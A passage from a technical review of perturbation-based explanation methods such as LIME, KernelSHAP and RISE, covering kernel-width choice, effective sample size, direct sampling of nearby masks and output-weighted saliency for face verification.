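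LIME's image masks don't benefit from these exceptions. Each mask is a random string of zeros and ones, and so a random corner of a hypercube, which Beyer and colleagues call one of the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. The condition holds for Euclidean distance with p = 2, because the number of hidden parts has a mean of d/2 and a variance of d/4, so the variance of the ratio is 1/d, which goes to zero as d grows. The unmasked original in LIME's table is an exact match, but it is only one row. Text masks don't meet the condition, because a single random draw sets how many words each copy loses, which keeps the distances spread out even in long documents.

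The theorem concerns ratios of distances, but under an exponential kernel the ratio of two masks' weights depends on the absolute difference between their squared distances. The standard deviation of h, √d/2, grows with d even as it shrinks relative to the mean. With 84 superpixels, the farthest of 1,000 random masks is only about 1.4 times as far from the original as the nearest, yet their weights under the unnormalised kernel of width 0.25 differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁷ (own calculations). Concentrated distances therefore produce nearly equal weights only if the kernel width grows with the distances or the distance is normalised.

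### The claim that LIME fails with many features

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, apply the nearest-neighbour result to LIME for tabular data. They argue that the kernel has the same weakness as the distance it uses, and that LIME computes the weights before it reduces the number of features. With many features, the kernel then treats all perturbed rows as about equally distant, so the explanation is no longer local and can't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

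In their credit scoring example, they trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on 100 variables from loan applications. The model predicted well, but many of LIME's coefficients were low and almost all the features appeared equally important. Their main study used 56,311 records from Italian financial institutions. For it, they kept only the 20 most important features, partly because they expected LIME to fail with more.

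The premise about the weights holds at LIME's default width. With four ranges per feature, the effective sample size is 99.9% of N for 100 features and still 99.3% for 20, so cutting the number of features does not make the kernel selective again. The paper describes a version of LIME that draws each feature from a normal distribution. For an applicant one standard deviation from the mean on every feature, the figures in that version are 96% for 100 features and 83% for 20 (own calculations), so the kernel is somewhat more selective with 20 features but still weak.

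The example also lacks a control to isolate the kernel as the cause. A boosted model with 100 inputs may spread its reliance over many correlated variables, in which case a flat explanation could be accurate. LIME also samples the features independently, which breaks those correlations and produces applicants unlike any in the data. It also has to estimate five times as many coefficients from the same number of perturbed rows. The results with 20 features don't settle whether the kernel is the cause, since Visani and colleagues obtained stable explanations with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty and unstable ones with another. A better test would use a model known to rely on five of 100 features and refit LIME's linear model to the same perturbed rows with several kernels.

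### Equal weights do not break the regression

A regression with equal weights can clearly separate relevant parts from irrelevant ones. In one example, an image has 100 superpixels and the classifier returns 1 only when two particular superpixels are both visible. With 1,000 coin-flip masks, all given a weight of 1, the regression assigns each of those two superpixels a coefficient of about 0.5. The other 98 coefficients scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.017 (own calculation).

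Too little variation in the outputs can ruin the map. If the same classifier needed eight superpixels instead of two, only one mask in 256 would show them all, or about four of the 1,000. Each relevant coefficient would be about 0.008, with a random error of about 0.004, so some of the 92 irrelevant superpixels would outrank relevant ones by chance (own calculation).

Rashid and colleagues show something similar with a photograph that their classifier labels "hyena" with 99.46% probability. They ran LIME with 1,000 masks and mean-colour fill, and averaged ten runs for each segmentation. With 50 superpixels, the classifier's outputs varied enough for the map to pick out the important superpixels. With 100, 150 and 200, the range of outputs narrowed progressively and the map became more confused. The default kernel was nearly flat throughout, with an effective sample size of 95% of N at 50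 superpixels and 99% at 200. Loss of locality in the kernel therefore explains little of the deterioration, which came mainly from the masks and the outputs they produced.

With near-uniform weights, the explanation becomes an average over all masks, as in the wide limit. It is still specific to the photograph, because every masked copy comes from it, but it describes copies with about half the photograph missing.

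Whether this matters depends on the model. Rashid and colleagues consider fitting LIME separately to masks that keep 10 superpixels, 20 superpixels and so on. If the coefficients would be the same in each fit, the average agrees with the local explanation and the weights are irrelevant. If the coefficients vary with the number of superpixels kept, the average can misdescribe the model's behavior near the original image.

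For example, suppose a credit model adds 0.4 to an applicant's risk score for a missed payment, but only if the applicant's income is in the lowest of four ranges. An applicant in the highest range has missed a payment, which has no effect on the score. LIME's perturbed rows put income in the lowest range about a quarter of the time, so the missed payment gets a coefficient of about 0.1 (own calculation). This is a reasonable account of how the model treats missed payments across incomes, but it is false as a reason for this applicant's score, because removing the missed payment would change nothing.

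### A check to run before trusting a map

The check needs only the stored masks and outputs, since the weights follow from the masks.

A first check is to plot the weights of the random masks from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale. An almost horizontal line means that the kernel gives the masks nearly equal weights, and a steep drop after the first few means that it has collapsed onto those few masks. Both this plot and the effective sample size should exclude the unmasked original, whose weight of 1 can distort them. At a width of 0.1 with 84 superpixels, including it would lower the effective sample size from about 450 to about 250 (own calculation).

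The next step is to compare the effective sample size with the number of masks, N, and the number of superpixels. A value above about 95% of N indicates a nearly uniform kernel. A value below the number of superpixels means that the ridge penalty, rather than the data, determines part of the map. Values only slightly above that number are also unsafe, because regression errors grow rapidly as the number of coefficients approaches the number of useful observations. These working thresholds come from the arithmetic above and have not been calibrated experimentally. The total weight should also be large compared with four times the ridge penalty. If the original image has more weight than all the random masks combined, the kernel width is too small for the way the masks were drawn.

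The last step is to refit with every weight set to 1 and compare the new map with the original. The original weights should first be rescaled to average 1, so that the penalty affects both fits about equally. Some difference is inevitable, so it should be compared with the random error in a map fitted to all the masks. To estimate that error, one can split the stored masks into two random halves, fit each half separately, and take half the typical difference between the resulting maps. If the weighted and unweighted maps differ by less than this error, the kernel has no detectable effect, as *ULIME* found for default weights, and the map should be described as an average over all masks.

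If they differ by more, the effective sample size helps to explain why. When it is several times the number of superpixels, the difference probably reflects how the model behaves near the original compared with how it behaves on average. When it is close to or below the number of superpixels, the difference may come from a handful of masks, and repeating the comparison with a fresh set will show whether it persists.

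A plot of the model's outputs is also useful, because the weights don't show whether the output is the same for almost every mask. Rashid and colleagues measure this by dividing the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs by the output on the original image. If the result is close to zero, the regression has little variation to fit, and changing the kernel width is unlikely to fix the map unless the masks change too.

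## Tuning the kernel width for each instance

LIME's surrogate is a linear approximation, so the right kernel width depends partly on how far from the instance the model stays roughly linear. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, point out that this distance varies across the input space, so a user who knows the model's shape in one region still doesn't know which width to choose in another.

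Suppose a model's output follows a sine wave as one feature changes. With evenly spread samples, the surrogate's slope is the average slope of the wave over the neighbourhood. A kernel width of a tenth of the wave's period preserves 82% of the true slope, a quarter of the period preserves 29%, and half preserves less than 1% (own calculations). Where the wave is twice as fast, the first width preserves only 45%.

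The right width also depends on how the samples' distances from the instance are spread. One version of tabular LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, so an unusual instance has few samples nearby. For an applicant whose income is two standard deviations above the mean, in a model with 20 features, LIME's default width gives the samples a weighted average income only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean (own calculation). The surrogate is then fitted mostly to ordinary applicants, although the kernel is centred on an unusual one.

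Coin-flip image masks largely avoid this second problem. If two photographs both have 84 superpixels, their masks have the same spread of distances, so the photographs need different widths only if their superpixels interact differently.

### How much the explanation changes

The SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich trained a random forest on simulated data in which one feature had a wave-shaped effect and the other was noise. Near the instance they explained, a line with a slope of −4.5 described the forest well, and a kernel width of 0.08 recovered that slope. A width of 2 gave an average slope of 0.64, which has the wrong sign. Widths of 0.05 and 0.1 produced good local lines, while widths of 0.5 and above produced nearly global ones.

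In a second simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope, although the upper limit varied between instances. Below 0.1 the coefficients scattered widely over 100 repeated runs, and above 0.7 they moved towards the average slope of 2.5. The usable range narrowed when the slope changed twice. When the true relationship was linear everywhere, any width that wasn't too small worked. The group therefore suggests the smallest width that gives stable coefficients.

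This was much harder to apply to real data. The group explained a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and counted how often each feature appeared among the top three as the width rose from almost 0 to 20. For one day, temperature, wind speed and weather were the stable choices at widths between 0.5 and 1. For some other days, the selection was unstable at small widths and became global as soon as it stabilised, so no width gave a stable local explanation.

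In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect on simulated data where the answer was 1 only if two features both exceeded a threshold, so each feature mattered only when the other was high enough. They varied LIME's kernel width from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points, and this dependence was clearer with narrower kernels.

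### Asking for a level of fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, let the user set the fit and then look for the widest kernel that achieves it. They measure fit by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. As the width grows, R² tends to fall and repeated runs tend to agree more closely, so the widest acceptable kernel should also be the most stable. The search maximises this score, where T is the requested R²:

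score = R² if R² ≤ T, and 2T − R² if R² > T

With T set to 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.97 scores 0.83, and one that gives 0.9 scores 0.9. Because R² varies between runs, Visani and colleagues choose the width with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some random widths and then concentrates on promising ones.

The method was first tested on a polynomial fitted to 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10. After 20 random trials and 40 refinements, the search settled on a width near 0.3. The method's kernel divides the squared distance by the width itself, so this corresponds to about 0.39 in LIME's formula (own calculation). The method was then used to explain a model of death risk trained on NHANES I, a US health survey with 79 features and 14,407 people. Tuning the width for two randomly chosen people, with 10 random trials and 30 refinements each, took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.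 One of them needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, and that person's explanation was less stable.

A short calculation shows what a fixed R² implies. Let b be the model's slope at the instance, c the rate at which the slope changes, and s the standard deviation of the weighted samples. For one feature and a smooth model (own derivation),

R² ≈ b² / ( b² + c²s²/2 )

An R² of 0.9 therefore requires s to be about 0.47 times |b/c|. This adapts the neighbourhood to the curvature, but it fails at a peak or trough, where b is zero. R² then stays near zero however narrow the kernel is, even though a slope of zero is the correct explanation. For a linear model, R² is 1 at every width, so every width scores 0.8 and the search cannot rank them. This is harmless because every width also gives the same coefficients.

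Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping LIME's ridge penalty. They see no reason to shrink the coefficients, because the sampled outputs come directly from the model and contain no measurement noise. In their toy example, the default penalty visibly flattened the fitted line when the kernel was narrow.

### Letting the residuals decide

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin object in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* (December 2025) that a fixed level of fit forces the same compromise on every instance. Their method has two levels. The inner level fits a weighted linear surrogate for a given width. The outer level chooses the width that minimises the Huber loss of the surrogate's residuals over all samples, weighted equally. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers.

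Before computing the outer loss, the method rescales the residuals by their own covariance, so their average square is always 1. Shrinking every residual by the same factor therefore does not lower the loss, which depends only on the residuals' relative sizes. If all residuals have size 1, the average loss is 0.5. If one residual in 100 has size 10 and the rest are zero, it is 0.095 (own calculations). The method thus favours a surrogate that fits most samples closely and misses a few badly.

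Porcari and colleagues tested it on a neural network that predicts the motion of a simulated unbalanced disk. They drew 1,000 samples around each of two instances and compared the result with two fixed kernel settings. A larger value of their parameter κ means a narrower kernel. The method set κ to 0.256 where the network was almost linear and to 3.377 where it was strongly curved, as they had expected.

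However, Porcari and colleagues also doubled the spread of the samples in the second case. After kernel weighting, the samples have a standard deviation in the disk's angle of about 0.41 radians in the first case and 0.36 in the second (own calculation from their formulas). The two neighbourhoods were nearly the same size, so most of the change in κ offset the wider sampling. Porcari and colleagues call their results preliminary. Testing for adaptation to curvature would require the same sampling spread at both instances.

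### Making the width matter less

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, leave the width alone and try to make the explanation less sensitive to it. They replace LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the sampled data with a prior, an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand. In the simplest case, with one standardised feature and equal weights, the new coefficient is a weighted average:

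β = [ λ · (prior estimate) + αW · (LIME's estimate) ] / ( λ + αW )

W is the total proximity weight, λ measures confidence in the prior, and α measures how precisely the surrogate fits the outputs. With λ/α = 20, one of the ratios tested, the prior contributes 4% of the explanation when W is 500 and half of it when W is 20 (own calculations). Narrowing the kernel reduces W, so the explanation moves towards the prior as the data become unreliable.

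To measure robustness, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths, then took the median of these ratios. A lower median means a more robust explainer. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was about as sensitive to kernel width as LIME, but it was clearly less sensitive when its priors were averaged from LIME explanations of similar instances.

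Robustness to kernel width isn't evidence of accuracy, since an explainer that returned the same map at every width would get a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but reply that a prior is evidence and that users should take it from sources they have reason to trust. Priors built from earlier LIME explanations are harder to trust, because those explanations also depended on a kernel width.

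### Scaling the width to the distances

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) explains models that combine several kinds of input, such as an image and a question about it. For each kind, it calculates the fraction of parts that a mask hides and divides it by that fraction's interquartile range across all masks (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). It averages the results to get a distance D, sets the kernel width to the median of D, and weights each mask by exp(−D²/width²).

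The rescaling stops short texts from dominating the differences between masks. When each word or superpixel is hidden with probability one half, the fraction hidden varies almost three times as much for 10 words as for 80 superpixels. After rescaling, the two vary about equally. As a side effect, hiding half the image adds 2.7 times as much to the distance as hiding half the text (own calculations).

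With only one kind of input, the interquartile range cancels out because it divides both the distance and the width. A mask at the median distance therefore always gets a weight of 0.37. For 84 superpixels and masks that keep each superpixel with probability 0.5, the effective sample size is about 96% of the number of masks (own calculation), so the kernel is nearly uniform. Basing the width on the median adjusts it to the scale of the distances but doesn't guarantee locality.

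LEMON has an optional step that comes closer to controlling this. It tries several weightings of the input types, scores the surrogate's fit on held-out masks, and subtracts a penalty if the effective sample size falls below a minimum. The published comparisons don't isolate the kernel's effect, because LEMON also uses a different type of regression from LIME.

### Choosing a width by effective sample size

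A simpler rule, proposed here as an illustration, is to choose each instance's width so that all instances have the same effective sample size. Widening an exponential kernel never lowers the effective sample size, so bisection can find the width by testing the middle of a range, keeping the half that contains the target, and repeating. The rule requires no model calls and, like the earlier checks, leaves out the original instance.

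Suppose a credit model has 20 standardised features, LIME draws 5,000 rows around the average applicant, and the target is 500 effective rows. For an applicant one standard deviation from the mean on every feature, the search for a kernel width between 0.5 and 3.5 goes as follows (own calculations, ignoring sampling noise).

| Width tried | Effective sample size | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1,707 | narrower |
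| 1.25 | 107 | wider |
| 1.63 | 698 | narrower |
| 1.44 | 327 | wider |
| 1.53 | 495 | stop |

An applicant at the mean needs a width of 1.10, and one who is two standard deviations away on every feature needs 2.20. If the width were 1.10 for every applicant, the effective sample size would be about 500 at the mean, 30 at one standard deviation, and only a few at two.

The weights again need rescaling to average 1. Here they add up to only about 7, so without rescaling, a ridge penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficients by about a sixth (own calculation).

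The rule prevents the kernel from collapsing onto a few rows, but it doesn't account for the model's curvature and can't create nearby samples. For the applicant at two standard deviations, the weighted rows average only 0.34 standard deviations from the mean on each feature. If LIME instead drew the rows around each applicant, the rule would give all three applicants the same width.

The same limitation is severe for images. With 84 superpixels, 1,000 coin-flip masks and a target effective sample size of 420 (five masks per superpixel), the kernel width is about 0.098 for every image. Weighting at this width cuts the effective sample by more than half, but brings the masks only slightly closer to the original image, raising the average number of superpixels kept from 42 to about 46 (own calculations).

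### Objections to tuning

A good fit is weak evidence that the kernel width is good. SLDS LMU warns that extremely narrow kernels can fit almost perfectly because they cover little more than one observation. Having few effective rows also inflates the fit. With 20 features and 25 equally weighted rows, a regression on outputs unrelated to any feature has an average R² of 0.83 (own calculation). To counter this, OptiLIME looks for the widest kernel at a given fit, the LMU group requires stable coefficients, and LEMON's optional step tests the fit on separate masks. The last approach addresses overfitting most directly, if enough of those masks have meaningful weight.

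Explanations made with different widths are also hard to compare. In the NHANES example, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. Visani and colleagues attribute the gap to individual characteristics, but the two explanations also used different kernel widths. They recommend reporting each explanation's fit and stability, which helps a reader judge each one separately but doesn't make the coefficients comparable. Refitting both surrogates at both widths would show how much of the gap comes from the width.

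A free parameter also lets users keep adjusting it until they get a map they like. Zhao and colleagues criticize the usual practice of trying several kernel settings to see whether the explanations make sense for this reason. Automatic tuning only reduces the problem, because the user still chooses the requested R², the Huber threshold, the prior or the target sample size. The base of an exponential output weight and the percentage kept in fixed-fraction selection raise the same concern. The best protection is to fix the setting before looking at any maps, use it for every instance, and report how the maps change at nearby values.

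Researchers still treat width selection as an open problem. In 2025, Stadler and colleagues described the choice as still under discussion and criticised the amount of computation OptiLIME needs, since it runs LIME repeatedly. At 5,000 rows per run, the 40 trials used for each NHANES explanation would take 200,000 model calls (own calculation). Reusing one stored sample would avoid most of them, although measuring stability would still require fresh samples. Porcari and colleagues report that most users rely on trial and error or a fixed weighting. In their revised paper, Bladen and colleagues find no widely accepted criterion for real data, where the true dependence between features is unknown.

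*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), identifies two other practical constraints on perturbation methods: the thousands of model runs that RISE-style methods need for each slide, and fills that don't look like tissue. Tuning the kernel width solves neither, because it only reweights outputs the model has already produced.

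## Sampling nearby masks instead of weighting distant ones

If the sampling rule never produces masks close to the original image, changing the kernel width can't compensate. The alternative is to build the kernel into the sampling rule, so that it produces nearby masks often and the fit weights every mask equally.

Suppose a method draws masks z from a distribution P and gives each one a proximity weight π(z). For any quantity g computed from a mask and its output, the weighted average equals a plain average under another distribution Q:

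Σ P(z) π(z) g(z) / Z = Σ Q(z) g(z), where Q(z) = P(z) π(z) / Z

Z is the mean weight under P. Since g can be the surrogate's squared error, a weighted regression on masks from P and an unweighted regression on masks from Q have the same solution given unlimited masks. *s-LIME* and *GLIME* both prove this.

With a limited number of model calls, the two methods can differ greatly in noise. Take an image with 10 superpixels and a narrow kernel that divides a mask's weight by 9 for each hidden superpixel. Of 1,000 coin-flip masks, only about 55 hide two superpixels or fewer, but they carry 93% of the weight. The other 945 model calls contribute little, and the effective sample size is about 7. Under this kernel, Q keeps each superpixel with probability 0.9. Drawing 1,000 masks from Q gives them all equal weight and makes random errors roughly a twelfth as large. With 20 superpixels, it would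 take about 20 million coin-flip masks to match the precision of 1,000 masks drawn from Q (own calculations).

The saving depends on how uneven the weights are. LIME's default image kernel gives nearly equal weights to masks drawn by coin flips, so sampling from Q instead would save almost nothing.

### GLIME

*GLIME* argues that weights can't make LIME's explanations local when the samples themselves are far from the original image. On ImageNet photographs, the typical distance between a masked image and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector. The samples also all lie between the photograph and the fill that replaces its masked superpixels. The superpixel that LIME ranked as most important often differed across six fills, even with more than 2,000 masks.

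One variant, GLIME-Binomial, keeps LIME's masks and fill but moves the kernel into the sampling. It assumes the unnormalised Euclidean kernel exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden superpixels, and keeps each superpixel independently with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The table applies this formula to an image with 84 superpixels at the four widths used in the experiments. The last column gives the effective sample size of 1,000 coin-flip masks under the same kernel, excluding the original image (own calculations).

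| Width σ | Chance of hiding each superpixel | Mean number hidden | Effective size of 1,000 coin-flip masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.00001 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.5 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 27% | 23 | a few |
| 5 | 49% | 41 | about 970 |

When the kernel is narrow, sampling from Q with LIME's usual ridge penalty also shrinks the coefficients much less than weighting does. The sampled regression matches the weighted one exactly only if its penalty is divided by Z, which is then tiny. The difference in shrinkage disappears as the number of masks grows, because the penalty's share of the loss falls to zero in both cases.

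The paper also derives how many masks are enough to bring the coefficients within a given error of their limit. Leaving out factors for the error and the confidence level, the bounds for d superpixels grow as follows:

- LIME, main text: d⁹ · 2^(8d) · exp(8/σ²)
- LIME, appendix: d⁵ · 2^(4d) · exp(4/σ²)
- GLIME-Binomial: d⁵ · exp(4/σ²)

In the appendix's version of the bounds, sampling nearby masks removes the factor 2^(4d), which is about 10²⁴ for 20 superpixels, but leaves the dependence on the width σ unchanged. Both bounds grow very quickly as the width shrinks, and at σ = 0.25 the factor exp(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ (own calculations). The bounds give a sufficient number of masks, so the gap between them doesn't prove that LIME needs exponentially more.

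The other variants add noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it. GLIME-Gauss uses Gaussian noise and fits an unweighted regression to the results, and other versions use Laplace or uniform noise. These variants need no fill, but their coefficients describe how the output responds to small disturbances, which may differ from how it responds when a whole object is removed.

The main experiments used one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes and two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. Stability was the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items) of the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from runs with different random seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME reached only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss were stable with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's surrogate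 explained almost none of the variation in the outputs at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while the GLIME variants fitted much better.

In control experiments, removing LIME's ridge penalty improved stability only slightly, while setting every weight to 1 improved it clearly at narrow kernel widths. This suggests that most of the instability came from having too few effective masks.

However, the experiments used Euclidean distance for LIME, with kernel widths from 0.25 upwards. The package's default cosine kernel is nearly flat, so its closest match is the control with equal weights, or the widest kernel tested, where weighting made little difference and LIME's maps closely resembled GLIME-Binomial's. The results are good evidence that sampling nearby masks fixes a collapsed kernel, but they don't show that LIME's default image settings need fixing.

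GLIME-Binomial's stability at the narrowest width also needs careful interpretation. On one photograph with 16,384 samples, its Jaccard index was 1.00, compared with 0.38 for LIME. If the sampling followed the formula, there would be only about a 14% chance that any of that many samples hid part of an image with 84 superpixels (own calculation). The regression would then probably be fitted to identical copies of the image, which produce the same map every time, even if that map reveals little.

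A comparison with ALIME, which weights samples by their distance in an autoencoder's embedding, fits this concern. With 128 samples, GLIME-Binomial scored 0.95 at the narrowest width and ALIME scored 0.62. At the widest, where GLIME-Binomial hides about half of the superpixels, both scored 0.49. GLIME-Gauss stayed between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width and sample size tested.

In a human study, ten participants rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped reveal the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure whether a map looks sensible or useful, which it can do without matching what the model used.

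### Drawing tabular samples around the instance

LEMON, a sampling method from 2023, applies the same idea to continuous tabular data. It is unrelated to the later explainer for mixed inputs by Qin and colleagues, which is also called LEMON.

LEMON picks a random direction from the instance and then a random distance r. In n dimensions, the volume at distance r grows as r^(n−1), so LEMON draws r with a density proportional to K(r) · r^(n−1), where K is the distance kernel. It computes this distribution numerically up to a maximum radius r_max, which lets it work with any kernel. For a kernel that is constant within that radius, this simplifies to r = r_max · U^(1/n), with U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

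The synthetic test used two classifiers, one whose positive region was a box and one whose positive region was a ball. The instance lay on the boundary, where only one feature mattered, so the correct direction for the surrogate's coefficients was known. With kernel widths between 0.1 and 0.4, LIME's coefficients drifted from that direction at around 10 to 20 dimensions. At 15 dimensions, LIME assigned substantial coefficients to features that had no effect near the instance. LEMON's coefficients stayed close to the correct direction as the number of dimensions grew.

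Judging by the effective sample size, LIME should fail at about this point. Suppose it draws 5,000 rows of standardised features around the average row, and the instance is one standard deviation from that average on one feature. With a kernel width of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 32 in five dimensions, and by ten dimensions a handful of rows at most dominate the fit (own calculation).

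The second test covered the Wine, Diabetes and Breast Cancer datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. It measured the surrogate's error on 50,000 fresh samples from the neighbourhood. LEMON had the lower error in all 54 combinations, by 50.8% on average. For a neural network on the Wine data at a width of 0.3, the error fell from 0.147 to 0.079.

The synthetic result is the stronger of the two because it compares the coefficients with a known answer. The second test draws its evaluation samples from the same kind of neighbourhood that LEMON trains on. This is fair if the user cares about that neighbourhood, but the widest ones contained implausible inputs. At LIME's default width on the Breast Cancer data, the evaluation samples lay on average 2,409 units from the instance, compared with 492 for the training data. A better fit there is weak evidence of how the model behaves on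 real patients.

### Stratified masks for images

Rashid and colleagues keep LIME's binary masks but spread them across all levels of masking. Choosing each superpixel by coin flip rarely produces masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of them, so the outputs can vary too little to fit.

Their strata are the possible numbers of kept superpixels, from 0 to k. For each mask, the method draws a probability q uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each superpixel with probability q. This makes all k + 1 strata equally likely. To correct for the oversampling of rare strata, it multiplies the proximity weight of a mask that keeps i superpixels by

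adj(i) = (k + 1) · C(k, i) / 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of masks in the stratum.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, with 1,000 masks and ten runs per setting. The outputs covered much more of the possible range than with coin flips. The coefficients also varied more relative to their mean, so some regions stood out in the maps instead of all scoring alike. The surrogate's average R² rose too. On the hyena photograph discussed earlier, the map kept highlighting the same spot as the number of superpixels grew. Where coin flips already produced a good range of outputs, the two methods gave similar maps.

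The correction makes these gains hard to interpret. With 84 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a mask that keeps half of them by about 7 and the weight of one that hides only eight by about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The nearby masks therefore widen the plotted range of outputs but have almost no influence on the regression. By the identity at the start of this section, the corrected fit estimates the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, but with fewer effective masks. Its 1,000 masks give about 250 effective masks for 50 superpixels, 190 for 84 and 125 for 200 (own calculations).

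In the last case, there are fewer effective masks than coefficients. Overfitting would then raise R², and noise would make the coefficients vary more. The experiments counted both changes among the improvements. The consistent spot on the hyena is harder to explain as noise. Testing a classifier whose relevant superpixels are known would show whether the corrected maps are more accurate or only have more contrast.

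Without the correction, the map would estimate something different, because lightly and heavily masked images would influence the coefficients as much as half-masked ones. Rashid and colleagues mention weighting all strata equally, an option motivated by Shapley values, but leave it for later work.

### Sampling mask sizes in KernelSHAP

Sampling masks in proportion to their weight is standard practice for KernelSHAP. Coin flips seldom produce the masks that the Shapley kernel weights most heavily. With ten parts, 1,000 coin-flip masks would have an effective sample size of about 116 under this kernel, excluding the full and empty masks (own calculation).

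Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe the usual procedure. It first draws m, the number of the n parts to keep, with probability proportional to the total kernel weight of all masks of that size, and therefore to 1/(m(n − m)). It then picks m parts uniformly at random. It always includes the full and empty masks. With ten parts, about 39% of the draws show or hide exactly one part, compared with 2% under coin flips (own calculation).

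The kernel already sets how likely each mask is to be drawn, so the draws need no further weights. A mask drawn three times needs only one model evaluation but counts three times in the regression. Olsen and Jullum point out that these counts add noise, since two masks of the same size should have equal weight but may be drawn a different number of times by chance.

Their solution replaces each count with its expected value, given that the mask came up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing the mask and L the number of draws, the weight is proportional to

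p / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

Using only the kernel weight p for the sampled masks performs poorly because it ignores the masks that were never drawn. With ten parts and 100 draws, the kernel weight of a mask showing one part is 70 times that of a mask showing five, but the corrected weights differ by a factor of only 2.2 (own calculation). There are 252 masks that show five parts, so the few that are drawn have to represent the rest.

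Besides using these weights, their best strategy pairs each mask with its complement, which hides what the first one shows, and includes every mask of the most heavily weighted sizes when the budget allows. To reach the same accuracy, it needed 50–95% fewer masks than the basic procedure and 5–50% fewer than the version in the SHAP library.

Part of the gain over the library came from more consistent pairing, which matters only when the number of features is even. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, the corrected weights still clearly outperformed the library's method, so they help on their own. All the experiments used tabular data with at most 20 features, where exact Shapley values were available for comparison. With 84 superpixels and 1,000 draws, few masks other than those showing or hiding a single superpixel would be drawn twice (own calculation), so the counts would contain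 less noise to remove.

### What direct sampling costs

Direct sampling replaces the kernel width with a keep probability or a noise level, which is easier to interpret but leaves the user just as free to choose the neighbourhood. In *s-LIME*, which draws equally weighted samples by dimming each superpixel slightly, the best setting varied between instances. For three time series explained on the same neural network, the surrogate fitted best at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

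Samples can also be too close to the input to be informative. A random forest's output is constant over small regions, so *s-LIME* returns coefficients of zero when all its samples fall inside one region. Those zeros are mathematically correct but don't show which features mattered. Binary masks have a similar problem. With 84 superpixels and a keep probability of 0.98, about 18% of the masks hide nothing, and each superpixel is hidden in only about 20 of 1,000 masks (own calculations). If the photograph contains redundant evidence, most of those masks may leave the score unchanged.

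Finally, sampling nearby masks makes it harder to check whether a map depends on the neighbourhood, because each setting usually needs a new set of model calls. Coin-flip masks can be refitted with any moderately wide kernel without new calls, but masks drawn for one narrow neighbourhood work poorly for another. For example, 1,000 masks of 84 superpixels drawn at a keep probability of 0.9 have an effective sample size of only about 100 when reweighted to estimate the map at 0.85, and about 690 when reweighted to 0.88 (own calculations).

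## Weighting masks by the model's output

Unlike LIME's proximity weights, RISE's output weights are unknown until the model has run on the masked inputs. Class scores often vary widely between masks. For example, hiding the lion in an image can lower the score for "lion" from near 1 to near 0. A model that compares two inputs instead returns a similarity or a distance, which may barely change from mask to mask.

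### From class scores to similarity

A face verification system turns two photographs into embeddings, computes their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), and declares a match if it exceeds a threshold. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to this task and called the result S-RISE. It masks one photograph, computes the similarity s between its embedding and that of the other, unmasked photograph, and uses s as the mask's weight:

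H(λ) = Σᵢ sᵢ · Mᵢ(λ)

A second run swaps the photographs. S-RISE does this for two pairs. One matches a face with another photograph of the same person, and the other matches the same face with a photograph of someone else. S-RISE then scales the maps by the difference in similarity between the pairs. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) cites earlier adaptations of RISE to faces from 2020 and 2022, but S-RISE shows the idea in its simplest form.

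Lu and Ebrahimi tested it on 50 such triplets with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. They removed the highest-scoring pixels until the model changed its decision. They had to remove 45% of the pixels when the map came from 10 masks and 21% when it came from 1,000, with no further gain after 500. These results show that the maps stabilize as masks are added, but without tests of other methods, we can't tell whether similarity weights are a good choice.

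### When the outputs barely differ

Meijer and Bos also began by using the distance to the reference item as the weight, but the differences mentioned earlier were typically less than 0.0001.

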